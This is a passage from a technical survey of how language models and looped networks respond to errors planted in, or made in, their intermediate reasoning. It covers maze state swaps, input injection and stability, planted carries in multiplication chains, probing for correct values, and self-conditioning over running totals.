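A likely reason is that natural errors fall on steps the model tends to get wrong, where its own calculation may well agree with the error, while artificial errors can fall on any step, including many that the model would get right. Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but they note that the model seemed to assign the original wrong step the highest probability. The difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, since Sudoku moves are easier to check than to find, and error recognition collapsed there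 too.

Making a mistake can make a model more likely to repeat it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a transformer that learns to search a tree with one correct branch and nine wrong ones. In its training data, the next choice is correct half the time and otherwise falls on one of four wrong branches, with a probability of 0.125 each. Suppose the only branch the model can identify is the wrong one it has just tried. It gives that branch a probability of 0.125 and splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, which get about 0.097 each. If it always picks the most likely option, it will return to the same wrong branch.

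Training on planted errors may still help models recover from planted errors. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. When some of the training solutions began with a flawed step, the model solved 24% of test problems that started with such a step, compared with 19% after the same training without flawed steps. Both versions solved 41% of ordinary problems. But the test had only 100 problems, and each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the flawed steps, so the test doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B became better at correcting its own mistakes.

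A more direct approach is to train a model on its own errors. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) takes a model's wrong partial solutions and trains it to continue them correctly, with the original problem still in the context. The loss covers only the continuation, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce the mistake. The looped arithmetic model could be trained the same way, by keeping the states in which it miscalculated a sum and requiring the right value on the next pass. If the model had written 3 for 7 + 15 + 3, going back to the equation would no longer be enough, and training would have to correct the addition itself.

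## Looped networks that read the input again on every pass

In a looped network, each pass through the repeated layers starts from the internal state left by the previous pass. That state is the network's intermediate estimate, although it never appears as text. Some looped networks receive the input only once, so the state must retain any information about it that later passes use. Others use *input injection*, which feeds the raw inputs into every pass.

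Many of these networks approach a *fixed point*, a state that another pass leaves unchanged. If an experimenter then disturbs the state, later passes may return it to the fixed point, leave it where it is or push it further away.

### Erasing a half-solved maze

The clearest test used convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters, instead of transformers. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained looped networks on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 passes, then ran them for more passes on larger mazes. They called input injection "recall". On every pass, a recall network joins the maze image to the current state, and an extra layer reduces the result to the size of the state.

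They wanted to prevent what they called overthinking, where a network solves a problem and then loses the solution if it keeps running. They also tried a new training method that runs the network for a random number of passes, then trains only the passes that follow, starting from the resulting state. This discourages behavior that depends on the number of passes and rewards improving partial solutions. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks without recall, meaning those that don't read the input again on every pass, solved none. Networks with recall solved an average of 83% with ordinary training and 97% with the new method.

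Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the state while the networks solved 13 × 13 mazes. They added random noise after the first pass, replaced the state with zeros, or replaced it with the state from 50 passes on a different maze. The table gives the share of mazes solved:

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise added | State set to zero | State from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
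| No recall, new training | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Recall, new training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The networks without recall could not recover after a replacement, because nothing about the original maze remained. The recall networks' success is more informative. Their new state also contained nothing about the original maze, so they could only have found the right path from the injected picture, not from a surviving copy of the answer or a correct earlier state. Bansal and colleagues give two different times for the zeroing, after 50 passes in the main text and after the first pass in the appendix, but the argument holds for both.

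The recall networks seem to have solved the maze again rather than repaired the old solution. Those trained with the new method needed an average of 22.1 passes when undisturbed, 22.5 after zeroing and 28.8 after the swap, so they took longer starting from a finished solution to the wrong maze than from a blank state. The ordinary recall networks also recovered, although they had not been trained on corrupted states like those Altabaa and colleagues used for their arithmetic model.

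Bansal and colleagues also changed the raw inputs without changing the state. After 50 passes, they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, and the recall networks solved the new maze within a few passes. They ran a similar test on prefix sums, where the network has to give the parity of all the bits up to each position in a string. When they flipped one input bit after 50 passes, the recall networks corrected their outputs, but took longer for bits near the beginning, which affect more of the outputs. The networks therefore kept using the input even after they had reached a correct answer.

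### Starting from any state

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) used a similar swap to measure how much a network's result depends on its starting state. The paper calls a network *path independent* if, for a given input, it ends up with the same behaviour from any starting state. For example, repeating the update x_new = (x + 1)/2 brings x closer to 1 from any starting value, while the result of repeating x_new = x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

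The network first runs on a batch of inputs from a state of zero until it settles. It then runs on each input again, starting from the final state of a different input. The network's score is the average cosine similarity between each input's two final states, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction.

They also used an optimisation method to search for starting states that would lead the network to a different result. This is a harder test than swapping in the state from another maze, because the search looks for the most damaging state it can find:

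| Task and network | Score | Usual accuracy | Accuracy from the damaging state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

Networks with higher scores tended to be more accurate when run for many passes, across different depths, learning rates and training methods. Some of the test problems were larger than those in training. Path-independent networks improved with extra passes, while the others got worse.

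Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks to test whether path independence caused the improvement. Starting half of the training examples from random noise raised both the score and the accuracy, as did varying the number of passes. Penalizing networks for reaching the same final state from different starts lowered both. The changes may have affected accuracy in other ways, but these results are better evidence than the correlation alone.

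Anil and colleagues limited this analysis to networks with input injection, and the scores still varied widely, so injection doesn't guarantee path independence. Injection is necessary, though, because a path-independent network without it would give the same output for every input. The network doesn't have to settle at a fixed point either, since one ended in a repeating cycle of states and still solved 99.98% of its mazes.

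### Why the old state has to shrink

A looped language model usually has some ordinary layers that process the text once, a block of transformer layers that it repeats, and some final layers that predict the next token. The layers in the block normally have skip connections, so the state from the previous pass carries over in full unless something reduces it.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write one pass as

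h_new = Ah + Be + R(h, e)

where h is the state, e is the processed input, A and B are matrices, and R contains the nonlinear parts, including attention. They leave out R to get a simpler system that they can analyse. In that system, each pass multiplies an error in h by A. The error eventually fades in every direction only if all of A's eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, meaning that their absolute values are below 1. The largest of these absolute values is the *spectral radius*.

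Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so its spectral radius is exactly 1. The linear system is then marginally stable, meaning it neither reduces nor amplifies an error. Any correction would have to come from R, which may just as well make the error grow.

Suppose the state is a single number, the input supplies the correct value of 21, and an experimenter plants 24. Four possible updates give:

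| Update | Next three states |
|---|---|
| h_new = h | 24, 24, 24 |
| h_new = ½h | 12, 6, 3 |
| h_new = h + 21 | 45, 66, 87 |
| h_new = ½h + ½ × 21 | 22.5, 21.75, 21.375 |

Halving the state without reading the input removes both the error and the answer. Adding the input to the full old state doesn't help either because, as Prairie and colleagues point out, injection by plain addition leaves A equal to the identity. The last update, the refinement rule from the pens example, recovers because it adds the input and gives the old state less weight.

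Another common method is to join the state and the input into one vector and multiply it by a learned matrix. A is then the half of that matrix that multiplies the state, and it no longer has to be the identity. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that if A's random starting weights are small enough, its spectral radius is almost certain to be below 1 in a very large model. The standard Xavier initialisation meets this condition, since it gives the weights a variance of 2/(3D) for a state with D entries, which makes the spectral radius about √(2/3), or 0.82.

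Training can push the spectral radius back up. In Prairie and colleagues' experiments, it reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged. Their Parcae model prevents this by making A a diagonal matrix whose entries have the form exp(−Δ exp(a)), which lies between 0 and 1 for any learned a and positive Δ. Of the five learning rates they tried, Parcae trained successfully at all five, the baseline looped model at one, and a version that normalised the state at two.

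Training doesn't always cause this problem, even without such a constraint. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 in three ordinary language models that other researchers had converted into looped ones. If the matrix had a single entry, 0.5, an error would fall to about 3% of its original size after five passes. These figures describe only the linear part of the update, so they don't show how quickly the whole model would recover.

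### What the whole update does

The nonlinear part contains most of the model, so a stable linear part doesn't guarantee a stable model. Blayney and colleagues therefore also examined the whole update in randomly initialised 12-layer models. They calculated its Jacobian, the matrix describing how one pass changes a very small error. In models that normalise only the inputs to attention and the feedforward network, injection moved the Jacobian's eigenvalues inside the unit circle. Without injection, the models were unstable under every normalisation scheme they tested.

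With injection, the model could reach a fixed point under most of these normalisation schemes. The exception was the scheme used by Ouro, a looped language model that normally has no injection. That scheme remained unstable even after Blayney and colleagues added injection, and they don't explain why.

Trained models differed in a similar way. The researchers ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far its earlier states were from the last one. Huginn, a looped language model with injection, settled quickly, as did Parcae and a converted version of Llama. Ouro kept drifting. Ouro lacks injection, but it also uses a different normalisation scheme, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause.

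A growing state can also look as if it has settled. In one type of model without injection, the state became so large that each pass barely changed its direction, so its cosine similarity to later states was high even though its size was still increasing.

To isolate the effect of the spectral radius, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with a single fixed number in place of A. They trained the models with at most 16 passes and tested them with up to 128. When the number was 0.25, the state and prediction quality remained steady beyond 16 passes, but when it was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse.

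### Fixed points that depend on the input

A network can settle without having used the input properly. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives three conditions for a useful looped network:

- *Local attraction*: when the state is close to a fixed point, further passes bring it closer.
- *Input dependence*: the fixed point changes in a meaningful way when the input changes.
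- *Geometry*: a broad range of weights satisfies the other two conditions, so training doesn't have to find an unusually precise combination.

The update h_new = ½h always approaches 0, whatever the input, so it has local attraction but no input dependence. Labovich proves that, for almost all choices of weights, a smooth network without input injection has only isolated fixed points. The input can determine which of these points the network reaches, but it can't move them. The proof depends on a technical assumption that Labovich considers mild but doesn't establish for transformers.

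If an experimenter plants an error by moving the state to a fixed point that belongs to another input, a looped network that doesn't reread the input stays there, because its later passes have no information about which of the two inputs it was given.

With injection, the fixed point x* can vary smoothly with the input x₀. If f is the update and the fixed point is locally attracting, then

dx*/dx₀ = (I − ∂f/∂x*)⁻¹ × ∂f/∂x₀

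In the update ½h + ½e, both derivatives of f are ½, so the formula gives ½/(1 − ½) = 1. Raising the input from 21 to 22 therefore raises the fixed point by 1.

Whether training finds such a fixed point depends partly on normalisation. Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess puzzles, sudoku and prefix sums, and found that normalising the state itself usually helped. In one sudoku model, the spectral radius of the whole update was 0.96 at the states where it settled, and 5.59 when recalculated at the same states without the normalisation steps. The best models with this normalisation beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on hard sudoku puzzles and 4.5 on hard chess puzzles. Together with the Ouro result, this suggests that normalisation can stabilise or destabilise a loop, depending on how it is arranged.

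Labovich's conditions cover only small errors. A fixed point may attract nearby states without attracting a state from a different problem, and the conditions don't determine how close a state must be to be attracted. The maze swaps and the search for damaging starting states are therefore stronger tests of recovery from large errors.

### Stopping the state from cancelling the input

Even when a looped network injects the input on every pass, the old state can cancel part of it. The second part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes *orthogonal injection* to prevent this. The method removes the part of the old state that lies along the input's direction before adding the input.

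Suppose the injected input is (2, 0) and the old state, after the usual shrinking, is (−1.5, 3). Ordinary injection adds them to get (0.5, 3), so the old state cancels three quarters of the input. Orthogonal injection first removes the state's component along the input, leaving (0, 3), then adds the input to get (2, 3).

Orthogonal injection also completely removes some planted errors. If an experimenter changes the −1.5 to 5, the result is still (2, 3). The looped block receives only this combined vector, so the error is gone after one injection. If the experimenter changes the 3 to 7, the block receives (2, 7) and may pass the error on. Whether injection removes an error depends on the error's direction, and involves no check of whether the state is right.

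Huang, Shi and colleagues compared orthogonal injection with Parcae's method in models with 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Orthogonal injection lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.3% to 1.4%. In the largest models, the two methods' average scores on a set of standard tasks were almost the same, at 59.26% and 59.22%. These results don't measure how well the models recover from a wrong intermediate estimate.

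Injection can also make a model worse at the kind of task that needs many intermediate results. In the first part of *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, the same researchers trained models with 730 million parameters that differed only in whether they had injection. For the design that repeats only its middle layers, the scores included:

| Test | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
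| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 48.3% | 54.9% |
| HumanEval+, programming | 28.7% | 34.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 62.0% | 59.5% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 32.8% | 29.2% |

They suggest that injection helps the model use instructions and examples in the prompt, but may keep pulling the state back towards the input when a calculation requires the state to move away from it. They didn't test this explanation, and they say they still need to repeat the training with different random seeds. The pattern would fit the trade-off in the general bounds between avoiding errors inherited from earlier steps and benefiting from those steps.

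### A reliable return to a wrong answer

That a state settles doesn't show that it depends on the input, and a fixed point that depends on the input can still give the wrong answer. Consider the update

h_new = ½h + ½(e + 3)

The network settles at 24 for e = 21 and at 33 for e = 30. It uses the input on every pass and returns to the same fixed point after any planted error, but its answer is always too high by 3. If an experimenter planted the correct value, 21, the network would replace it with 24. The looped arithmetic model could have the same problem with any sum it consistently gets wrong.

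Labovich's sudoku models also show that settling and accuracy can come apart. The table gives four models with one transformer layer. "Direct" injection mixes the input into the state itself, while "indirect" injection uses it only to calculate the changes to the state:

| State normalised? | Injection | Learning rate | Inputs on which the model settled | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
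| No | Direct | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
| No | Direct | 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |
| Yes | Direct | 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 16.2% |
| Yes | Indirect | 0.001 | 2 of 5 | 37.1% |

The second model settled on four of the five easier puzzles but solved none of the hard ones. The fourth settled least often and solved the most hard puzzles. Settling on easier puzzles is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve harder ones. Labovich didn't check for settling on the hard puzzles, so the table doesn't show how often the models settled on those.

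Path independence may be more informative. On prefix sums, Anil and colleagues found that the networks were more often correct on individual problems where different starting states led to the same result. They suggest using this agreement to check an answer when the correct one isn't known. But the update that settles at e + 3 would pass the check every time, so agreement can't prove that an answer is right.

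The maze experiment avoids this problem because Bansal and colleagues compared the final path with the correct one. After the swap, their recall networks settled on the correct path through the original maze.

### Planted errors in looped language models

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the maze experiment with a looped language model by replacing its internal state with one from a different prompt. The stability experiments on Huginn, Parcae and Ouro tracked internal states without altering them, so they don't show how those models would respond to such a replacement.

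Huginn starts every run from a random state and applies the same block on each pass, so replacing its whole state with new random numbers halfway through would amount to starting again. With enough passes left, the model should do about as well as usual. Swapping in a state from another prompt would be a harder test, because that state contains a plausible answer to the wrong question and Huginn's training never starts from such a state.

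The closest experiment changes what a looped model stores about earlier tokens. Normally, a token's second pass uses the attention keys and values from earlier tokens' second pass. To save memory, some researchers keep only the keys and values from the final pass and use them on every pass. Huang, Shi and colleagues report that this barely changes Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics problems but makes Ouro's collapse.

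They found a similar contrast among their own models with 1.6 billion parameters. The change reduced accuracy on these problems from 50.6% to 21.2% in a model always trained with five passes, while a model trained with varying numbers of passes still reached 47.9%. Both models had input injection, so injection alone didn't make them tolerate the change. However, the replacement keys and values came from a later pass on the same text and were not deliberately wrong, so the experiment tests whether a model can work with a different version of its own results, not whether it can reject an error.

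Input injection would also treat a mistake in a written chain of thought differently from one in the internal state. If a looped language model has already written "3 × 7 = 24", the 24 is part of its input, and every later pass injects it along with the 3 and the 7. Even if the internal state settles perfectly, the answer may be based on the 24, because injection doesn't distinguish the original question from the model's own mistake.

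## Multiplication and grid paths: fine-tuned models that follow the planted value

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model builds on a wrong number in its written working. They trained a small language model on long multiplication and on a path-finding puzzle, then changed one number in each chain of working. On multiplication, 74% of the altered chains ended with the result a program would have calculated from the changed number.

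Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a finished model with 1.5 billion parameters, by training it further on a narrow task. They generated 100,000 problems for most problem sizes, used 90% for training and kept the rest for testing.

### Changing one carry

The model multiplies as children learn to at school, one digit at a time from the right. At each step it writes a product, the digit to keep and the carry. For 8493 × 7, the first line is "3*7=21, digit 1, carry 2". Zhu and colleagues changed that carry from 2 to 4, deleted everything after it and let the model continue:

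| Product | Original chain | Chain with the planted carry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | digit 1, carry 2 | digit 1, carry 4 |
| 9 × 7 = 63 | digit 5, carry 6 | digit 7, carry 6 |
| 4 × 7 = 28 | digit 4, carry 3 | digit 4, carry 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56 | digit 9, carry 5 | digit 9, carry 5 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The second digit should be 5, because 63 + 2 = 65. With the planted carry, 63 + 4 = 67, so the model wrote 7 and gave the final answer 59471.

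The model had several ways to avoid this. Both factors were still in its context, and the 21 in the same line implied a carry of 2. The model had also written the 2 before Zhu and colleagues replaced it, so its internal state at that point already favoured 2.

In a longer problem, the error would stay the same size. If this row belonged to 8493 × 8877, the final answer would be 75,392,381 instead of 75,392,361. The next row, 8493 × 70, would correctly be 594,510, which isn't ten times the 59,471 in the row above, but the chain has no step for comparing rows.

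### How often the model followed the planted value

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on multiplications of two four-digit numbers and on 4 × 4 grids. They replaced one number in each chain with another of the same length. If the number had two or more digits, they kept its first digit, so the replacement was still roughly the right size.

On multiplication, the output matched the program's in 7,383 of 9,999 cases. For the grids, Zhu and colleagues show the success rate only as a bar in a chart, and describe the multiplication rate as "significantly lower". They sorted the 2,616 failures on multiplication into five kinds:

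| Kind of failure | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model skipped the written digits, usually when multiplying by 0 or 1 | 1,291 |
| Addition | It added the rows incorrectly | 767 |
| Reconstruction | A row's result didn't match the digits written for it | 496 |
| Miscellaneous | Other errors | 56 |
| Copying | A row's result didn't appear correctly in the final addition | 6 |

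A failure means only that the model's output differed from the program's. That output could be the correct product or a new wrong number, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many were correct, so the model recovered in at most 26% of cases. Some of the reconstruction errors may be real repairs, since a model that wrote the digits for 59471 and then gave the row's result as 59451 would be counted among them.

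The 74% also includes cases where the altered number was the final result of the chain, so the model only had to copy it into the answer.

### Why training rewards following

As with the boxes of pens, training on correct chains rewards the model equally for using the written value and for recalculating it. For the second digit from the right of 8493 × 7, the model can look up the written carry or multiply 3 × 7 again. The written carry was always correct in training, and using it took less computation than recalculating, especially further to the left, where the carry into the fourth column depends on all three columns before it.

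The model may not be able to recompute values late in a chain from the question in one step. Without a chain, it struggled to multiply two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit in another experiment, where they trained the model on 5 × 5 grids with a shortened chain. The model had to do up to three comparisons and additions between one written value and the next, instead of one. They could still use probes to read the next value from the model's internal states if the value had one or two digits, but almost never if it was larger.

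A single carry is much easier to recalculate, and models of this size can learn to redo one step. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on planted errors, and it corrected nearly all the artificial errors in its multiplication chains. The two experiments used different chain formats, but together they suggest that Zhu and colleagues' model followed the carry because of its training, not because 3 × 7 was too hard for it.

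### A shortcut that looks like recovery

In another example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000 as one row of a longer problem. If this was the first carry, the next digit should become 5 instead of 6, because 6 × 1 + 9 = 15, and the row should come to 8,057,000. The model did change the next digit, but it still gave the correct result for the row, 7,967,000.

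The model reached the right value here without responding to the error. It had learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the other number, so it didn't use the digits and carries it had written for that row. Copying was simpler and gave the right result in every training chain. Someone who checked only the answer would count this as a silent bypass, and the right value may have come from the raw inputs, since 7967 appears in the question as well as at the top of the row.

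The planted carry of 9 should have been easy to spot, because a carry in correct long multiplication is never more than 8. The largest possible sum at one step is 9 × 9 + 8 = 89. The training chains contained no carry of 9, but the model still used the planted value to calculate the next digit.

An experimenter could compare rows to test whether a model corrects wrong carries or takes a shortcut. A model that detects wrong carries should correct them when multiplying by 7 as well as by 1. The experimenter could also change the 7967 at the top of the row to 7867 and leave the digits below it correct. A model that copies the number at the top would then write 7,867,000.

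Rows that multiply by 0 or 1 allow shortcuts that could noticeably inflate a recovery rate. They make up about 18% of rows in random four-digit problems, and a test set with more of them would make the same model look better at recovering.

The grid puzzle can hide an error in a different way, because the correct procedure sometimes discards the wrong value. The task is to find the path from the top left to the bottom right with the largest sum, moving only right or down. For each cell, the model writes the best sum so far by adding the cell's number to the larger of the sums above and to the left. Take a grid with 10 and 20 in the top row and 50 and 30 in the bottom row. The best sums are 10 and 30 in the top row, then 60 and 90 in the bottom row. If an experimenter changes the top-row sum of 30 to 39, the last cell still uses the larger sum, 60, so a model that follows the planted value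 perfectly still gets the right answer, 90. If the experimenter changes the 60 to 69 instead, the answer becomes 99.

### Other models and tasks

Zhu and colleagues studied one small model on two tasks with a fixed procedure, and its training chains contained no errors. The training data of general-purpose models includes people correcting themselves, so these models may respond differently to planted errors.

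Models without narrow fine-tuning can also follow a planted value. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave ordinary Qwen3 models a list of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The models had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the name each fact led to. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then replaced one of those names with another from the list, leaving the fact that contradicted it in the prompt. Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the planted name in 88.2% of cases, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B in 67.6%.

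They also left the text unchanged and replaced the internal states at the written stop with states from a run that had a different name there. This changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases, so later steps seem to read the value from that position. Kudo and colleagues' swaps in Qwen2.5-7B also worked at the last place where the chain stated a variable's value.

Models follow the planted value less consistently in other settings. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models from four families react to edits in their intermediate results but don't reliably revise their answers to match.

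Removing a written carry has a different effect from replacing it with a wrong one. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) blocked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's attention to the step that applied a carry in addition problems. This disrupted the answer no more than blocking a random step. Also blocking the previous step, where the model had calculated the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair of steps. One explanation is that the model can get a missing carry from the previous step, although blocking both steps also disrupted other digits. Zhu and colleagues' model had a similar source in the 21, but with the 4 planted, no carry appeared to be missing.

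### Whether the correct value is still inside the model

A model's internal states often contain information about the correct value just before it writes a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, simple classifiers read the first digit of the correct sum from Gemma 2 2B's internal states in over 90% of three-digit additions. The model answered about half of all the additions wrongly, so the classifiers must have been right on at least roughly 80% of its errors.

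Other classifiers could read the two original numbers at layer 5, but the sum became readable only in much deeper layers. This suggests that the classifiers reading the sum were not doing the addition themselves. The paper concludes that the internal states probably hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the classifiers learn to sharpen.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small models could detect a wrong number already in the text. They asked the models whether solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" were valid. All four models could do these sums without a mistake. Yet Qwen-2.5-1.5B, from the same family as Zhu and colleagues' model, told the wrong solution from its correct counterpart in only 12% of pairs. This rose to about 60% when the error appeared in only one of the two places, as in "5 + 8 = 16.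 Thus, Jane has 13 apples".

The models mostly checked whether the two written numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to *consistency heads*, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the result with those of the final answer. The correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers. A layer can attend only to what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so a check in layer 12 can't use a sum that first appears in layer 22.

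The model already had the correct value, but in layers too high for the check to use. To make that value available earlier, the researchers copied the internal state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

The same could be true of the planted carry. On the grid task, Zhu and colleagues' probes could read the next number only from about layer 20 onwards. If carries work the same way, the correct 2 would be in the upper layers while the lower layers of the next step read the written 4. Zhu and colleagues didn't look for the 2 after planting the 4, so this is a guess.

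Dalton could also read carries from Olmo's internal states, but replacing those states with ones from a problem with the opposite carry did not produce the expected answer in any of 64 tests. A learned method for choosing what to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases, though Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

A trace of the correct value can also disappear from a model's internal states. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses a probe to read from Qwen3-8B's internal states whether a file is locked. The probe scored 0.93 for one file, where 0.5 is guessing. Changing every written statement about the lock to its opposite lowered the score to 0.17, which means the probe mostly gave the false state. This edit was more thorough than Zhu and colleagues' because it changed every statement and the model then read the altered text from the start, so no internal state from before the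 error could remain.

Attempts to use these traces for repair have had limited success. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* used its classifiers to flag suspicious steps and prompted the model to redo them. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong. On harder mathematics problems, Yuan found that asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points, and that revising only the solutions known to be wrong raised it by just one point. In each case, the model tried again only after an outside prompt.

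## Running totals over many turns: errors the model made itself

When Zhu and colleagues planted a wrong carry, the result changed, but the model worked out the other digits as usual. Over a long series of answers, errors can also make later steps less reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that language models keeping a running total made more new mistakes when their record already contained wrong answers, an effect they called *self-conditioning*.

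### The task

The first message contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each later message names one word. The model has to look up that word's number, add it to the total so far and reply with the new total. If the messages name "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how reliably a model carries out a plan, so they provided the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the words. The model doesn't have to recall facts or decide what to do next. In the main experiments, it writes only the total, with no working.

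The models tested were Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two given numbers, stayed nearly perfect over long runs. Keeping a running total was harder, and combining it with the lookups was harder still. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model computed MD5, a standard digital fingerprint, through a long chain of tool calls. Most runs that failed did so because the model mishandled the values it was carrying forward, and few failed because of arithmetic errors. Each failed run had one original error, which then spread to later steps.

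### What counts as a mistake

Throughout the running-total task, the dictionary and all the earlier words remain in the context. A model could in principle recompute the total from the beginning at any turn, but doing so earns no credit in the main score.

*Turn accuracy* is the share of replies that update the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. Suppose the record shows 67 after "coach" instead of 57, and the next word is "doubt":

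| Reply | What the model did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Carried the wrong total forward: 67 − 64 | Correct |
| −7 | Recovered the true total | Wrong |
| 13 | Made a new mistake | Wrong |

An old error carried forward therefore doesn't lower turn accuracy. New mistakes lower it, and repairs would too, but a model that answers without writing out its working can hardly have made many repairs. Even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, failed when a single turn contained two words, so it could not have added up dozens of them again in one reply.

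### Self-conditioning

Accuracy could fall over a long run because long contexts are harder to process. To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so they differed only in their errors.

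Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give the values for each model and error rate. Larger models lost less accuracy with length but more from errors in the history, an effect called self-conditioning. It also appeared in very large models that answered without thinking first.

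Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict the next token. A text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total, so a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to produce one. In-context learning would have the same effect, because 99 wrong replies are 99 examples of not following the rule. The models' earlier errors affected their later answers even though the correct numbers were in the context.

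Something similar may happen to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs that found a tool call off the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in deviations at the next call, after controlling for the model and the task. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Their judgment is weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

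### Shorter histories, self-checks and votes

Gemma 3 12B performed better as Sinha and colleagues limited its context to fewer of the most recent turns, because the context then contained fewer old errors. This method suits the task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word.

But a shorter history also removes raw inputs. Without the earlier words, the model can't recalculate the total, so a wrong total in the last visible turn stays wrong. The improvement therefore comes from hiding the bad examples, not from going back to the original inputs.

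Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total at every turn and, if necessary, add up the whole history again. This sends the model back to the raw inputs, but recalculating the total at each of 100 turns takes 5,050 additions instead of 100. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working did better at first, but they ran out of context sooner and their performance fell more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

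Majority voting helped only slightly. At each turn, Gemma 3 12B produced several answers, and the most common one became its final answer. Together, the answers used about as many tokens as writing out the working would have. All the answers were based on the same history, so voting could cancel out random slips but not a bias that the history caused.

### What thinking changes

In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers, and Sinha and colleagues removed these passages from the history after each turn. With thinking on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

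One explanation is that a thinking model calculates its answer afresh instead of imitating its earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier turns. They suggest that reinforcement learning trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns weakened the influence of those turns.

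The thinking models must have added each new number correctly to the wrong previous total, because their turn accuracy stayed stable. Turn accuracy counts the true total as a mistake when the previous total is wrong, so a model that correctly added up all the words again would have scored nearly zero with a completely wrong history. Thinking stopped the old errors from causing new ones, but it didn't correct the total.

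Writing out the steps isn't enough to produce this effect. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their working still made more mistakes when their history contained errors. Their history included their old working, unlike Qwen3's, because they stopped writing any when it was removed. They were also trained differently from Qwen3, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A direct test would keep Qwen3's old reasoning, including any errors, in its history.

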